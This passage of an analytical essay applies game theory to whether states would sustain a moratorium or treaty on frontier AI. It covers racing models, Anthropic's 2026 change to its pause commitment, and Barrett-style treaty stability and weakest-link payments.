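A fourth outcome is possible when one state is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, so it gains little by racing. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing alone. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and only the laggard races, which is a two-state version of the single-defector problem.

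Putting other values into the same formulas gives these ranges of C:

| Setting | Both race | Trust game | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| No gap, more luck (σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| No gap, smaller advantage (W = 0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |

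More luck in the race favours restraint because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A smaller advantage for the winner also favours restraint because there is less to win. A gap between the states can encourage or discourage restraint, depending on C. If C is 2, evenly matched states could pause if they trusted each other to do the same, but a state that is 0.2 behind will race. If C is 5, evenly matched states still need that trust, but states separated by the same 0.2 gap will pause without it.

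Here the same number determines both the danger of racing and the speed it gains, so a lower risk does not simply make racing more attractive. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, evenly matched states would both race when C is below about 2.9 and both pause when C is above 5.2.

The model makes a moratorium look easier to sustain than it would be, because a state that "pauses" can still win. If both states pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence, so each already has a 50% chance of the prize. For a lone racer with a 15% risk, the temptation to race therefore ends at a ratio of 1.6, compared with the break-even ratio of 5.7 in the earlier calculation. Pausing in this model is closer to careful development than to a halt. Under a real halt nobody gets the prize, so a defector has more to gain.

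Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters from leading researchers, the government safety institutes founded since 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In their model, though, the room for a moratorium depends on how governments weigh the danger against the prize, and a government can come to take the danger more seriously and value the prize more at the same time.

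### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

Many critics of a moratorium think racing is the better choice whatever other states do. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. On this view, a state that breaks out of an agreement could gain a permanent lead within months, so each state is tempted to break out and equally afraid that others will. The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without using it and so keep the power to retaliate, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concludes that mutual restraint works only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

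That figure depends on an unstated assumption about C. In the table of break-even ratios, 50% is the point where restraint becomes worthwhile if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same boundary and notes how quickly it moves. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the race a trust game, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the boundary, but it still matters within the trust game because, as the second table above shows, a state that dreads losing needs much more assurance before it will hold back. Aschenbrenner's point about fear therefore holds even where the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

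*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, offers a third version of the critics' view, treating AI development as a prisoner's dilemma among many players. Its main real-world evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But drones are weak evidence on this question, because building more of them does not threaten to destroy the builder.

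Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, their name for a trust game. They start from an assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would overpower the armed forces of a nuclear state. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that strong would also threaten its own builders if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow the government at home. A state has to survive all three dangers to win. In their illustrative game, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better on average by cooperating if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine, so checks on compliance could be far from perfect.

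This argument works against anyone who accepts the premise about military power. It doesn't establish which game the states are in, because Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the chance of losing control and say only that a non-negligible danger is enough. By the break-even calculation, a 5% danger is enough only if catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Their tolerance for imperfect checks is also somewhat at odds with their assumption that states dread domination as much as extinction. In the example where C is 50, that assumption lowered the acceptable chance of a racing rival to 23%.

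*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the racers' game and revises its payoffs in two steps. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

| Outcome for one state | Racers' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
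| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects several separate dangers, including misuse, a preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Most of these would remain even if engineers learned to control the systems. Five independent risks of 3% each, for example, combine to a risk of 14%, which cuts the break-even ratio from 32 to 6. The second reflects doubt that the first AGI would bring world domination, since the leader might need to be several generations ahead, and rivals could steal the model's weights.

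Even in the last column, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The case against racing therefore depends on factors the table omits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Including it would lower the payoff for racing alone below 3 and turn the game into a trust game. They also argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race between governments, since state investment in frontier systems was small and developers were still publishing the weights of many frontier models. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what.

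The RAND Corporation's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show most plainly that the two camps are describing one game with different numbers. In their model two countries develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

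(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game if the inequality runs the other way. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, for example, the boundary is at a cost of 2. One of the two countries is bound to develop AGI in this model, so it is about the speed of development and cannot say whether states would accept a halt.

A second version lets the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait. Restraint is then easier if the normal pace is more profitable in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. This suggests that an agreement would be harder to keep as AGI got closer. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly concludes that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

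Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk so far outweighs the prize that there is hardly a dilemma. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that anyone who expects a defector is imagining leaders who don't understand the threat. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies, because nobody wins a nuclear war. If they are right that p is 95% or more, their conclusion follows, since almost any fear of death then outweighs the prize. The comparison with North Korea is less reassuring, because its leaders can be sure that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation, whereas experts still dispute the danger of building a superintelligence. And at the 5% risk that Yudkowsky and Soares concede could tempt a reckless state, any government whose ratio of C to V is below 19 would expect to gain from racing.

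### Why one optimist is enough

The disagreement is therefore mostly about p, C and the size of the prize, and a majority cannot settle it. Suppose ten states all consider catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good. Nine of them put its probability at 15%, where the break-even ratio is 5.7, so none of the nine would race alone. The tenth puts it at 5%, where the ratio is 19, so it races. A government acting on the average estimate of 14% would have held back. The most optimistic state decides the outcome, a pattern philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

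If one state races because it puts C low, others may follow. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, but their thresholds also apply when states disagree about it. Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. An optimist that puts C at 1 races whatever its rival does. A rival that puts C at 5 would pause if the optimist did, but races because the optimist races. A rival that puts C at 10 pauses anyway, leaving the optimist to race alone. More trust would not help in either case, because the rival is already right to expect the optimist to race.

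Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this among the limits of their model. They conclude that the incentives of the United States and China could favour cooperation if both came to believe that the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. For this to work, each government must be worried and also know that the other is.

Governments that agree about the danger could also value the stakes differently. A regime that expects to fall soon has less to lose and more to gain than a secure one. Leaders may also have private reasons to defect. One reader of the forum post observed that a superintelligence might let an ageing ruler live almost indefinitely. The post's author doubted that many government leaders think this way yet.

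Better evidence about p would help most, but developers have trouble producing it. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of Claude, reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real materials have also been ambiguous, and they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If a developer with full access to its own model cannot determine how high the risk is, two rival governments could go on disagreeing about it in good faith.

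### A company that stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic is a documented case of a developer changing its policy because of rivals it considers less careful. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, though the existing safeguards stayed in place. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

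The main reason Anthropic gives is close to the minimum rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

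Besides competition from rivals, Anthropic cited ambiguous evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future security requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. RAND had concluded in a report that the highest of these requirements, protection against the most capable state hackers, was currently impossible.

The remaining promises are conditional. Anthropic says that if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says that if there is strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level have contained the risk, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind. A player in a trust game behaves the same way. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a developer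 with a comfortable lead also gives up less by holding back.

The earlier promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. They were critical of the new policy at first, and they still worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use it as an excuse. They also think an actual pause would have been a more credible warning than any written report. But they came to see the new policy as better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, because the old rules gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company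 closely believe it broke its commitments.

The company's reasoning has a weakness that neither criticism removes. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can argue that the world is safer with it in the race. If several developers believe they are the most careful, they can all keep going for the sake of safety, though at most one of them can be right.

A company's decision is limited evidence about states because their stakes differ. Anthropic can lose customers and researchers to a rival, but it does not face conquest. Companies in the same country, unlike states, also have a government above them that can impose the same limits on all of them at once, so that none falls behind by complying. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed every relevant developer, and Williams and Freund argue that it should therefore push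 harder for regulation. But a national law would solve the problem only within that country, and a government deciding whether to pass it would still have to consider what developers elsewhere might do.

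## When does a treaty among many states enforce itself?

A treaty could extend the same limits to developers in other countries, but there is no authority above governments to enforce it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats the lack of an enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties. Without an outside enforcer, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it and that members are willing to carry out the punishments they threaten.

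A treaty among many states can fail because a member breaks it, or because a state never joins or later leaves, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that both count as "defection" in the theory of repeated games, although international law treats them very differently. States recognise a norm that they must comply with the treaties they sign, but no norm obliges them to sign.

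### Breaking a treaty

Barrett's model has N identical states that each cooperate or defect. If z states cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets −c + dz, where c is what a state gives up by cooperating, b is what each cooperating state adds to a defector's payoff, and d is what each adds to a cooperator's payoff. Barrett assumes that c is greater than d, so a state that cooperates alone has a negative payoff, and that d is at least b. He also assumes that a state does better by defecting whatever the others do, but that each extra cooperator raises the states' total payoff. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

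Suppose b and d are both 3, c is 4, and there are five states.

| Other states cooperating | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 |

A state always gains 1 by defecting. If the states played only once, they would all defect and get 0, although each would get 11 if all cooperated.

States deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to punish defection. The harshest threat, which game theorists call Grim, is that everybody will defect forever after any defection. A defector then gains 1 in the first year and loses 11 in every later year. Even a state so impatient that it valued each year's payoff at a tenth of the previous year's would keep to the treaty.

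Grim's threat is not credible. After a defection, the five states would each get 0 every year if they kept up the punishment, but 11 if they agreed to forgive the defector and cooperate again. No state gains by abandoning the punishment alone, but all of them gain by abandoning it together, and a government that expects them to do so has no reason to fear the punishment. Because diplomats can reopen a treaty at any time, Barrett requires punishments to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the states imposing them would not all prefer to call them off.

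A milder strategy, called Getting-Even, can pass this test. A state that has defected for one year must cooperate for a year while all the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. During that year the returning defector gets −1 and each of the others gets 3. Whether the others would go through with it depends on how many states there are:

| Number of states | Each punisher's payoff from punishing | Payoff from forgiving at once | Cost of punishing |
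|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 8 |

With two states, the victim prefers a year of punishment to immediate forgiveness, so the threat is credible. With three states, the two victims would rather forgive. Each additional state adds 3 to the loss from punishing, because the punishers have to stop cooperating with one another to hurt a single defector.

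In general, a punisher gets b during the punishment and would get −c + dN by forgiving. The threat is therefore credible only if b is at least −c + dN, or in other words if

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In the example the right-hand side is 7/3, so two states can sustain full cooperation and three cannot.

Barrett shows in an appendix that it doesn't work to reduce the losses from punishment by having only some of the other states punish. The states that kept cooperating during the punishment would get less than under full cooperation, so they would press for forgiveness. Payments among the victims would not help, because their total payoff is always highest when either all of them punish or none do.

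### Many members, small gains

The limit varies enormously with the payoffs, as Barrett's three numerical cases show.

| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Most states that can sustain full cooperation | Each state's gain at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 | 1 |

With the middle set of numbers, the model's assumptions hold only for six or seven states, so the states cannot achieve full cooperation in either case.

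With the last set of payoffs, 150 states can sustain a treaty, but each gains only 1, a benefit of 150 minus a cost of 149. The same states could not sustain full cooperation under the payoffs in the top row, even though each would gain 446 from it.

This is because the condition can be rearranged to require that each state's gain from full cooperation, −c + dN, be no greater than b, the benefit a defector gets from one other state's cooperation. If the treaty is worth more than that to its members, they will not suspend it to punish anyone. Barrett concludes that treaties among nearly all states hold only when there is little to gain from them. Similarly, in two other models in his 1994 paper, treaties could do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries shared a resource.

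### Never joining

To work out which states would sign a treaty, economists look for a stable coalition, meaning a group of signatories that meets two conditions. The treaty must be internally stable, so that no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable, so that no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

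In Barrett's membership game, states first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to cooperate, and each outsider chooses for itself. Barrett assumes that signatories always comply, in order to see how much a perfect norm of compliance would achieve. For the same five states, with b and d at 3 and c at 4, the results are:

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total | Would a member leave? | Would an outsider join? |
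|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 | no | no |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 | yes | no |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 | yes | no |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 | yes | – |

A single signatory would lose by cooperating, so it doesn't cooperate. Two signatories cooperate and get 2 each. If one of them left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get 0, so neither leaves. An outsider gets 6 and would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. Once three or more have signed, any member can gain 1 by leaving, because the rest will keep cooperating. Two states therefore sign and three free-ride, for a total payoff of 22, compared with 55 if all five cooperated.

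The decision to sign has become a game of chicken, because every state would rather stay out as long as two others sign. If the states announced their decisions one after another, the first three would refuse and the last two would have to sign.

Even with perfect compliance, full cooperation in this example is limited to two states, the same limit as in the repeated game, where compliance was not assumed. Barrett's explanation is that the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left. A treaty that can deter states from leaving can therefore also deter them from cheating.

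### A result that depends on the cost curve

Most later models agree with Barrett. Grabisch and colleagues report that without extra incentives the stable coalition typically has two or three members, and never more than four if benefits and costs are quadratic, which is a common assumption. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, work through the case in which a unit of a summation good is worth 1 to every state and providing q units costs q²/2, the cost that Low, Middle and High faced. Three states sign, however many there are, and the treaty achieves a fraction

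12(N − 2) / [N(N − 1)²]

of the possible gain. That is 45% with five states, 12% with ten and 0.1% with a hundred.

Karp and Simon then argue that economists' pessimism about large treaties came from an assumption all their models shared, that the cost of one more unit of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate. When benefits are proportional to total effort, this assumption limits a stable treaty to at most three members, but dropping it allows a stable treaty of any size.

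An example about electricity illustrates their argument, with numbers chosen here to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose ten states burn coal, and each unit of pollution that any state cuts is worth 1 to every state. Switching to gas cuts half a unit and costs 0.8. Switching to solar power cuts a whole unit and costs 5.4. If all ten sign and switch to solar, each gets 10 − 5.4 = 4.6. If one leaves, the other nine do better with gas, which gives each of them 3.7, than with solar, which would give 3.6. The state that left then gets 4.5 from their smaller cuts, which is less than the 4.6 it got as a member. The treaty among all ten is therefore stable, and nobody has to threaten a punishment, because switching to gas is in the other nine states' own interest once one leaves.

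A treaty in which only two states switch to gas is also stable, with a total gain of 8.4 instead of 46. The large treaty is also fragile, because a member would gain 0.1 by leaving if solar power cost 5.6 instead of 5.4. Karp and Simon acknowledge that the stability of large treaties can depend on small differences like this. They show that Barrett's pattern is not a general law, but do not show that large treaties are easy to keep. They also cite three laboratory studies that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest version of the game.

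### Patience instead of punishment

In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) model states that can abandon a treaty and negotiate again as often as they like, without sanctions or payments. The states form a small treaty, give it up in the next period and try again, until a round of talks produces a large one. Members stay in the large treaty because they expect that if one left, the rest would dissolve it, and new talks might produce only a small one. The rest would dissolve it because negotiating again leaves them better off than keeping a weakened treaty, so Barrett's objection to punishments that hurt the punishers doesn't apply.

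In one of their examples, with fifteen states, a unit of pollution benefits the polluter by 1 and harms every state by 0.475. A single round of negotiation produces a treaty with three members, but a treaty among all fifteen can last if states value the next period's payoff at more than 52.5% of the present one's. This threshold is 1 minus the damage a unit does to each state, so greater damage makes a large treaty easier to keep, which is the reverse of Barrett's pattern.

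Karp and Sakamoto accept that states will renegotiate, but deny that states can always move straight from a poor treaty to one everybody prefers. A state outside the treaty may agree that a larger treaty would be better for all and still wait for another outsider to join first. This seems a fair description of many climate talks.

However, whether the talks succeed depends on how likely states think success is. If a new large treaty looked easy to get, members would leave the old one, hoping to free-ride on the next. If it looked impossible, they would settle for a small treaty. In another fifteen-state example, where states value the next period at 70% of the present one, a seven-member treaty requires states to believe that each round has between a 10.7% and 11.3% chance of success. At those odds, success takes about nine rounds on average. Climate negotiators have had several decades to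 keep trying, but a treaty on frontier AI that took nine rounds might come too late.

### Do states keep their promises anyway?

Some international lawyers think this literature overemphasises punishment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to comply with the treaties they sign. They acknowledge that this can't be proved statistically, but defend it as the more useful assumption for anyone trying to improve compliance. Officials have limited time, so they follow an established rule instead of weighing its pros and cons every day. Negotiators have usually adapted the treaty to their governments' interests before signing. Anyone in a ministry who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Chayes and Chayes therefore argue that many breaches are not deliberate. They also consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

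Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this may not show much cooperation, because states may be choosing treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She attends concerts there and in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, hears about equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. The paper therefore focuses on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

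Deeper treaties need stronger punishments because they make cheating more profitable. In Downs and colleagues' illustration, two states start with tariffs of 100% and discount the future at 5% per period. To keep a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, they need only threaten to suspend it for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of arms control partly supports this argument. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let each side increase its number of land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads by 40%. But the later START treaty cut warheads by 40% with no special provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues partly discount START because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what the two sides would have built without the treaty. Discounting it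 is reasonable, but doing so leaves few cases that could count against their theory.

Barrett thinks the two camps were arguing about compliance when participation matters more. In the five-state example, both signatories comply perfectly, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but the states still lose 33 of a possible 55 because the other three never sign. Downs and colleagues are then right that cooperation is shallow, but weak enforcement among members need not be the cause. A treaty most needs a way to make staying out unattractive, such as the trade restrictions on non-members in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

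For frontier AI, the argument about depth is more worrying. A treaty requiring a halt would be very deep, because the leading states would have to give up something they are investing in heavily. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with this one.

### Minimum participation clauses

Many treaties have a clause that stops them from taking effect until a minimum number of states have ratified them. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties have one. In the five-state example, a clause requiring all five would make every state's signature decisive. A state would get 11 by signing and 0 by refusing, because without its signature no treaty would take effect.

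The clause works only if the other states would really let the treaty fail. Suppose four have ratified and the fifth refuses. If the four follow the clause, they get 0 each, but if they ignore it and go ahead with the treaty, they get 8 each. They will probably ignore it, and a fifth state that foresees this can refuse and get 12. The clause has the same weakness as Grim. Under Barrett's strict test, the highest credible minimum in this example is two, which is the number of states that would have signed without the clause.

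Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why states that know they will want to free-ride accept minimum-participation clauses. In their model, which determines both the minimum and the number of signatories, a binding minimum sustains a treaty among some of the states. They take this to explain why the clauses are so common.

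Barrett doubts that minimum participation clauses usually serve to deter free riders, because most treaties end up with more members than the minimum. He suggests that the clauses may usually help states coordinate instead. They let a state that is willing to join if enough others do ratify early without the risk of bearing the costs almost alone.

In a treaty on frontier AI, the clause would have to name the states able to build the systems in question, since a simple count of states would be of little use. If limits protected nobody unless all of those states joined, a threat to abandon the treaty if one stayed out would also be more believable than in Barrett's example.

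### Where AI limits break the assumptions

The states in Barrett's model are identical, so only the number of signatories matters. For frontier AI, which states sign matters far more than how many. Grabisch and colleagues describe a climate model with unequal states in which large stable treaties appear only if they include members that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty among 150 states without advanced chips would likewise be easy to keep but nearly useless. The small number of capable states is also an advantage, because two states can always sustain full cooperation in Barrett's model.

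Barrett also assumes that every state can see what the others do, so it knows whom to punish and when. But AI developers can make progress in secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

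Monitoring can reduce this problem, but it costs money and may not work indefinitely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that two rival powers can keep a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to react. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Detecting secret violations also doesn't stop a state from breaking the limits openly. To address open violations, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on nonproliferation and enforcement, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

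Getting-Even also depends on repeated interaction, because a state that defects this year will accept a year of punishment only if it wants the others' cooperation afterward. A state that had gained a decisive lead in AI might not need their cooperation, and the others might no longer be able to punish it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares possible AI agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race; an agreement is more stable when that improvement is smaller.

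Finally, defection in Barrett's model does no lasting harm. If states defect for a year, they lose that year's benefits and can then cooperate as before. But if the members of an AI treaty punished a defector by resuming development themselves, they might add to the danger they signed it to avoid, and nobody could undo a catastrophe.

It is unclear whether the prospect of irreversible harm makes states more or less willing to hold back. In the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of passing a tipping point strengthens free riding, raises emissions and shrinks stable coalitions. Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can instead encourage restraint. In their model of two AI firms, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and can happen only while the most advanced AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race if the danger is low, but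 if it is high they slow down to the speed of safety research without an outside enforcer. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

A simple case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the risk of disaster is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety. Slowing down together then pays both firms better than racing together if the yearly risk is greater than

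(1 − g) × (growth in profits when both race),

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety research moves at half the top speed, the boundary is a risk of about 10% a year. These firms count only their own lost profits, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives should be willing to slow down at a much lower risk.

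The two models probably disagree because danger builds up differently in each. Emissions add up, so a state outside a climate treaty is safer when the members cut theirs, and it can take advantage of those cuts by polluting more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, and a leader that keeps racing cannot count on its rival's restraint to protect it.

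## Is a treaty easier to keep when one failure ruins it for all?

If danger depends only on the most advanced project, the other states' restraint cannot protect a state that keeps racing. In Barrett's five-state example, a member gained by leaving because the rest kept cooperating. Under the minimum rule, a member that left would lower safety for everyone, including itself. This suggests that a treaty limiting AI should hold with little enforcement, because no state can free-ride if every state is needed.

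Jack Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison, another economist, tested this idea in the laboratory. They noted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, perhaps because many public goods are not simple sums of individual contributions. They expected free riding to be rarest with a weakest-link good and most common with a best-shot good. The theory held up well for all three rules when subjects chose in turn, but less well when they chose simultaneously. Governments limiting AI would often have to choose simultaneously, because developers can work in secret.

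The hopeful argument also holds only if the states want roughly the same level or can pay one another, and if they know what level keeps them safe.

### States that want different levels

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, apply a membership game like Barrett's to weakest-link goods. The signatories choose the contribution that is best for them as a group, and the lowest contribution by any state sets the level of the good for all.

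Identical states don't need a treaty in this model if they reach their best equilibrium unaided, because that equilibrium is already the joint optimum. Caparrós and Finus also consider states that tend to fall short of it but coordinate better inside a treaty. Identical states then gain from signing, and the only stable treaty includes them all.

When states differ, no treaty that raises the level of the good is stable without payments between them. Such a treaty must include the state that wants the least, and that state does better outside it. For example, three states called Low, Middle and High might value each unit of the good at 2, 4 and 6. Without an agreement, they can sustain a level of 2. A treaty among all three would choose a level of 4, where their combined net benefit is highest, but Low would do better outside it.

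| State | Net benefit at level 2 | Net benefit at level 4 | Level if this state alone leaves the treaty | Its net benefit after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| High | 10 | 16 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Total | 18 | 24 | – | 23.5 |

Low gets nothing from the treaty and would get 2 by leaving, so it leaves. High would lose 2.5 by leaving, because Low and Middle would then choose a level of only 3. Middle neither gains nor loses by leaving, because Low and High would choose 4 without it.

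A transfer (a payment, in money or in kind, for a higher contribution) can keep Low in the treaty. To stay, the three states need at least 2, 8 and 13.5, a total of 23.5. The treaty produces 24, which leaves 0.5 to spare. High has to pay Low at least 2 and will pay at most 2.5.

Caparrós and Finus prove that when states differ and can make transfers, there is always at least one stable treaty that raises the level and leaves every state better off. They point out that no result this general holds for summation goods. The proof starts by pairing the least interested state with a more interested one. Low and High would jointly choose a level of 4, for a combined net benefit of 16. If either left, the treaty would end and their net benefits would fall to 2 and 10. The treaty therefore gives them a gain of 4 to share, far more than the 0.5 left over in the treaty among all three.

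Middle's signature weakens the treaty in this example without raising the level. It makes leaving more attractive to High, because Low and Middle would still have a treaty with each other. If they could credibly threaten to dissolve it, High would get only 10 by leaving and would be willing to pay up to 6. But the threat is not credible, because Low and Middle together get 9 by keeping the treaty and 8 by dissolving it.

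### Paying the reluctant state

High would have to pay only after checking that Low had provided 4, because Low would still prefer a level of 2 however rich an advance gift made it. Low would then have to trust High to pay. The free-rider problem is gone, but the states still need a way to verify contributions and keep promises.

An unconditional gift can work when a country wants the good but can't afford it, as with some poor countries and smallpox. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested this with 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair of students played 30 rounds, one as a rich country and the other as a poor one. In each round they could make gifts and then contribute to the good, whose level was the smaller of the two countries' totals. Some could give only cash, which the recipient could spend on anything, while others could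 give only in kind, by contributing directly to the other country's part of the good.

In theory, the form of the gift should have made no difference in any of these games, but cash produced more of the good when the two countries' wealth was fairly similar (6.25 against 3.75), and gifts in kind produced more when it was very unequal (8.25 against 1.75). The players generally provided too little of the good in either case. When the rich players could choose, they preferred to give in kind, even where cash would have served them better. The experiment shows that being able to pay is not enough to produce the best outcome. It didn't test payments made in return for compliance, which an AI treaty would need.

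Free riding can also return in a new form, because keen states may each leave the payment to somebody else. Suppose one state values a unit at 2 and two others value it at 5. The best level is still 4, with a total payoff of 24. But the payoffs each state could get by leaving while the other two stayed add up to 24.75, so no set of payments can keep all three in. One keen state then pays the reluctant one to provide 3.5, and the other keen state benefits without contributing to the payment. This smaller treaty still achieves about 94% of the possible gain.

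The next table compares several groups of three states. In each group, the valuations add up to 12, so the best level is 4 and the highest possible total is 24.

| Valuations | Level without a treaty | Gain from a full treaty | Total needed to keep everyone in | Does a full treaty hold? |
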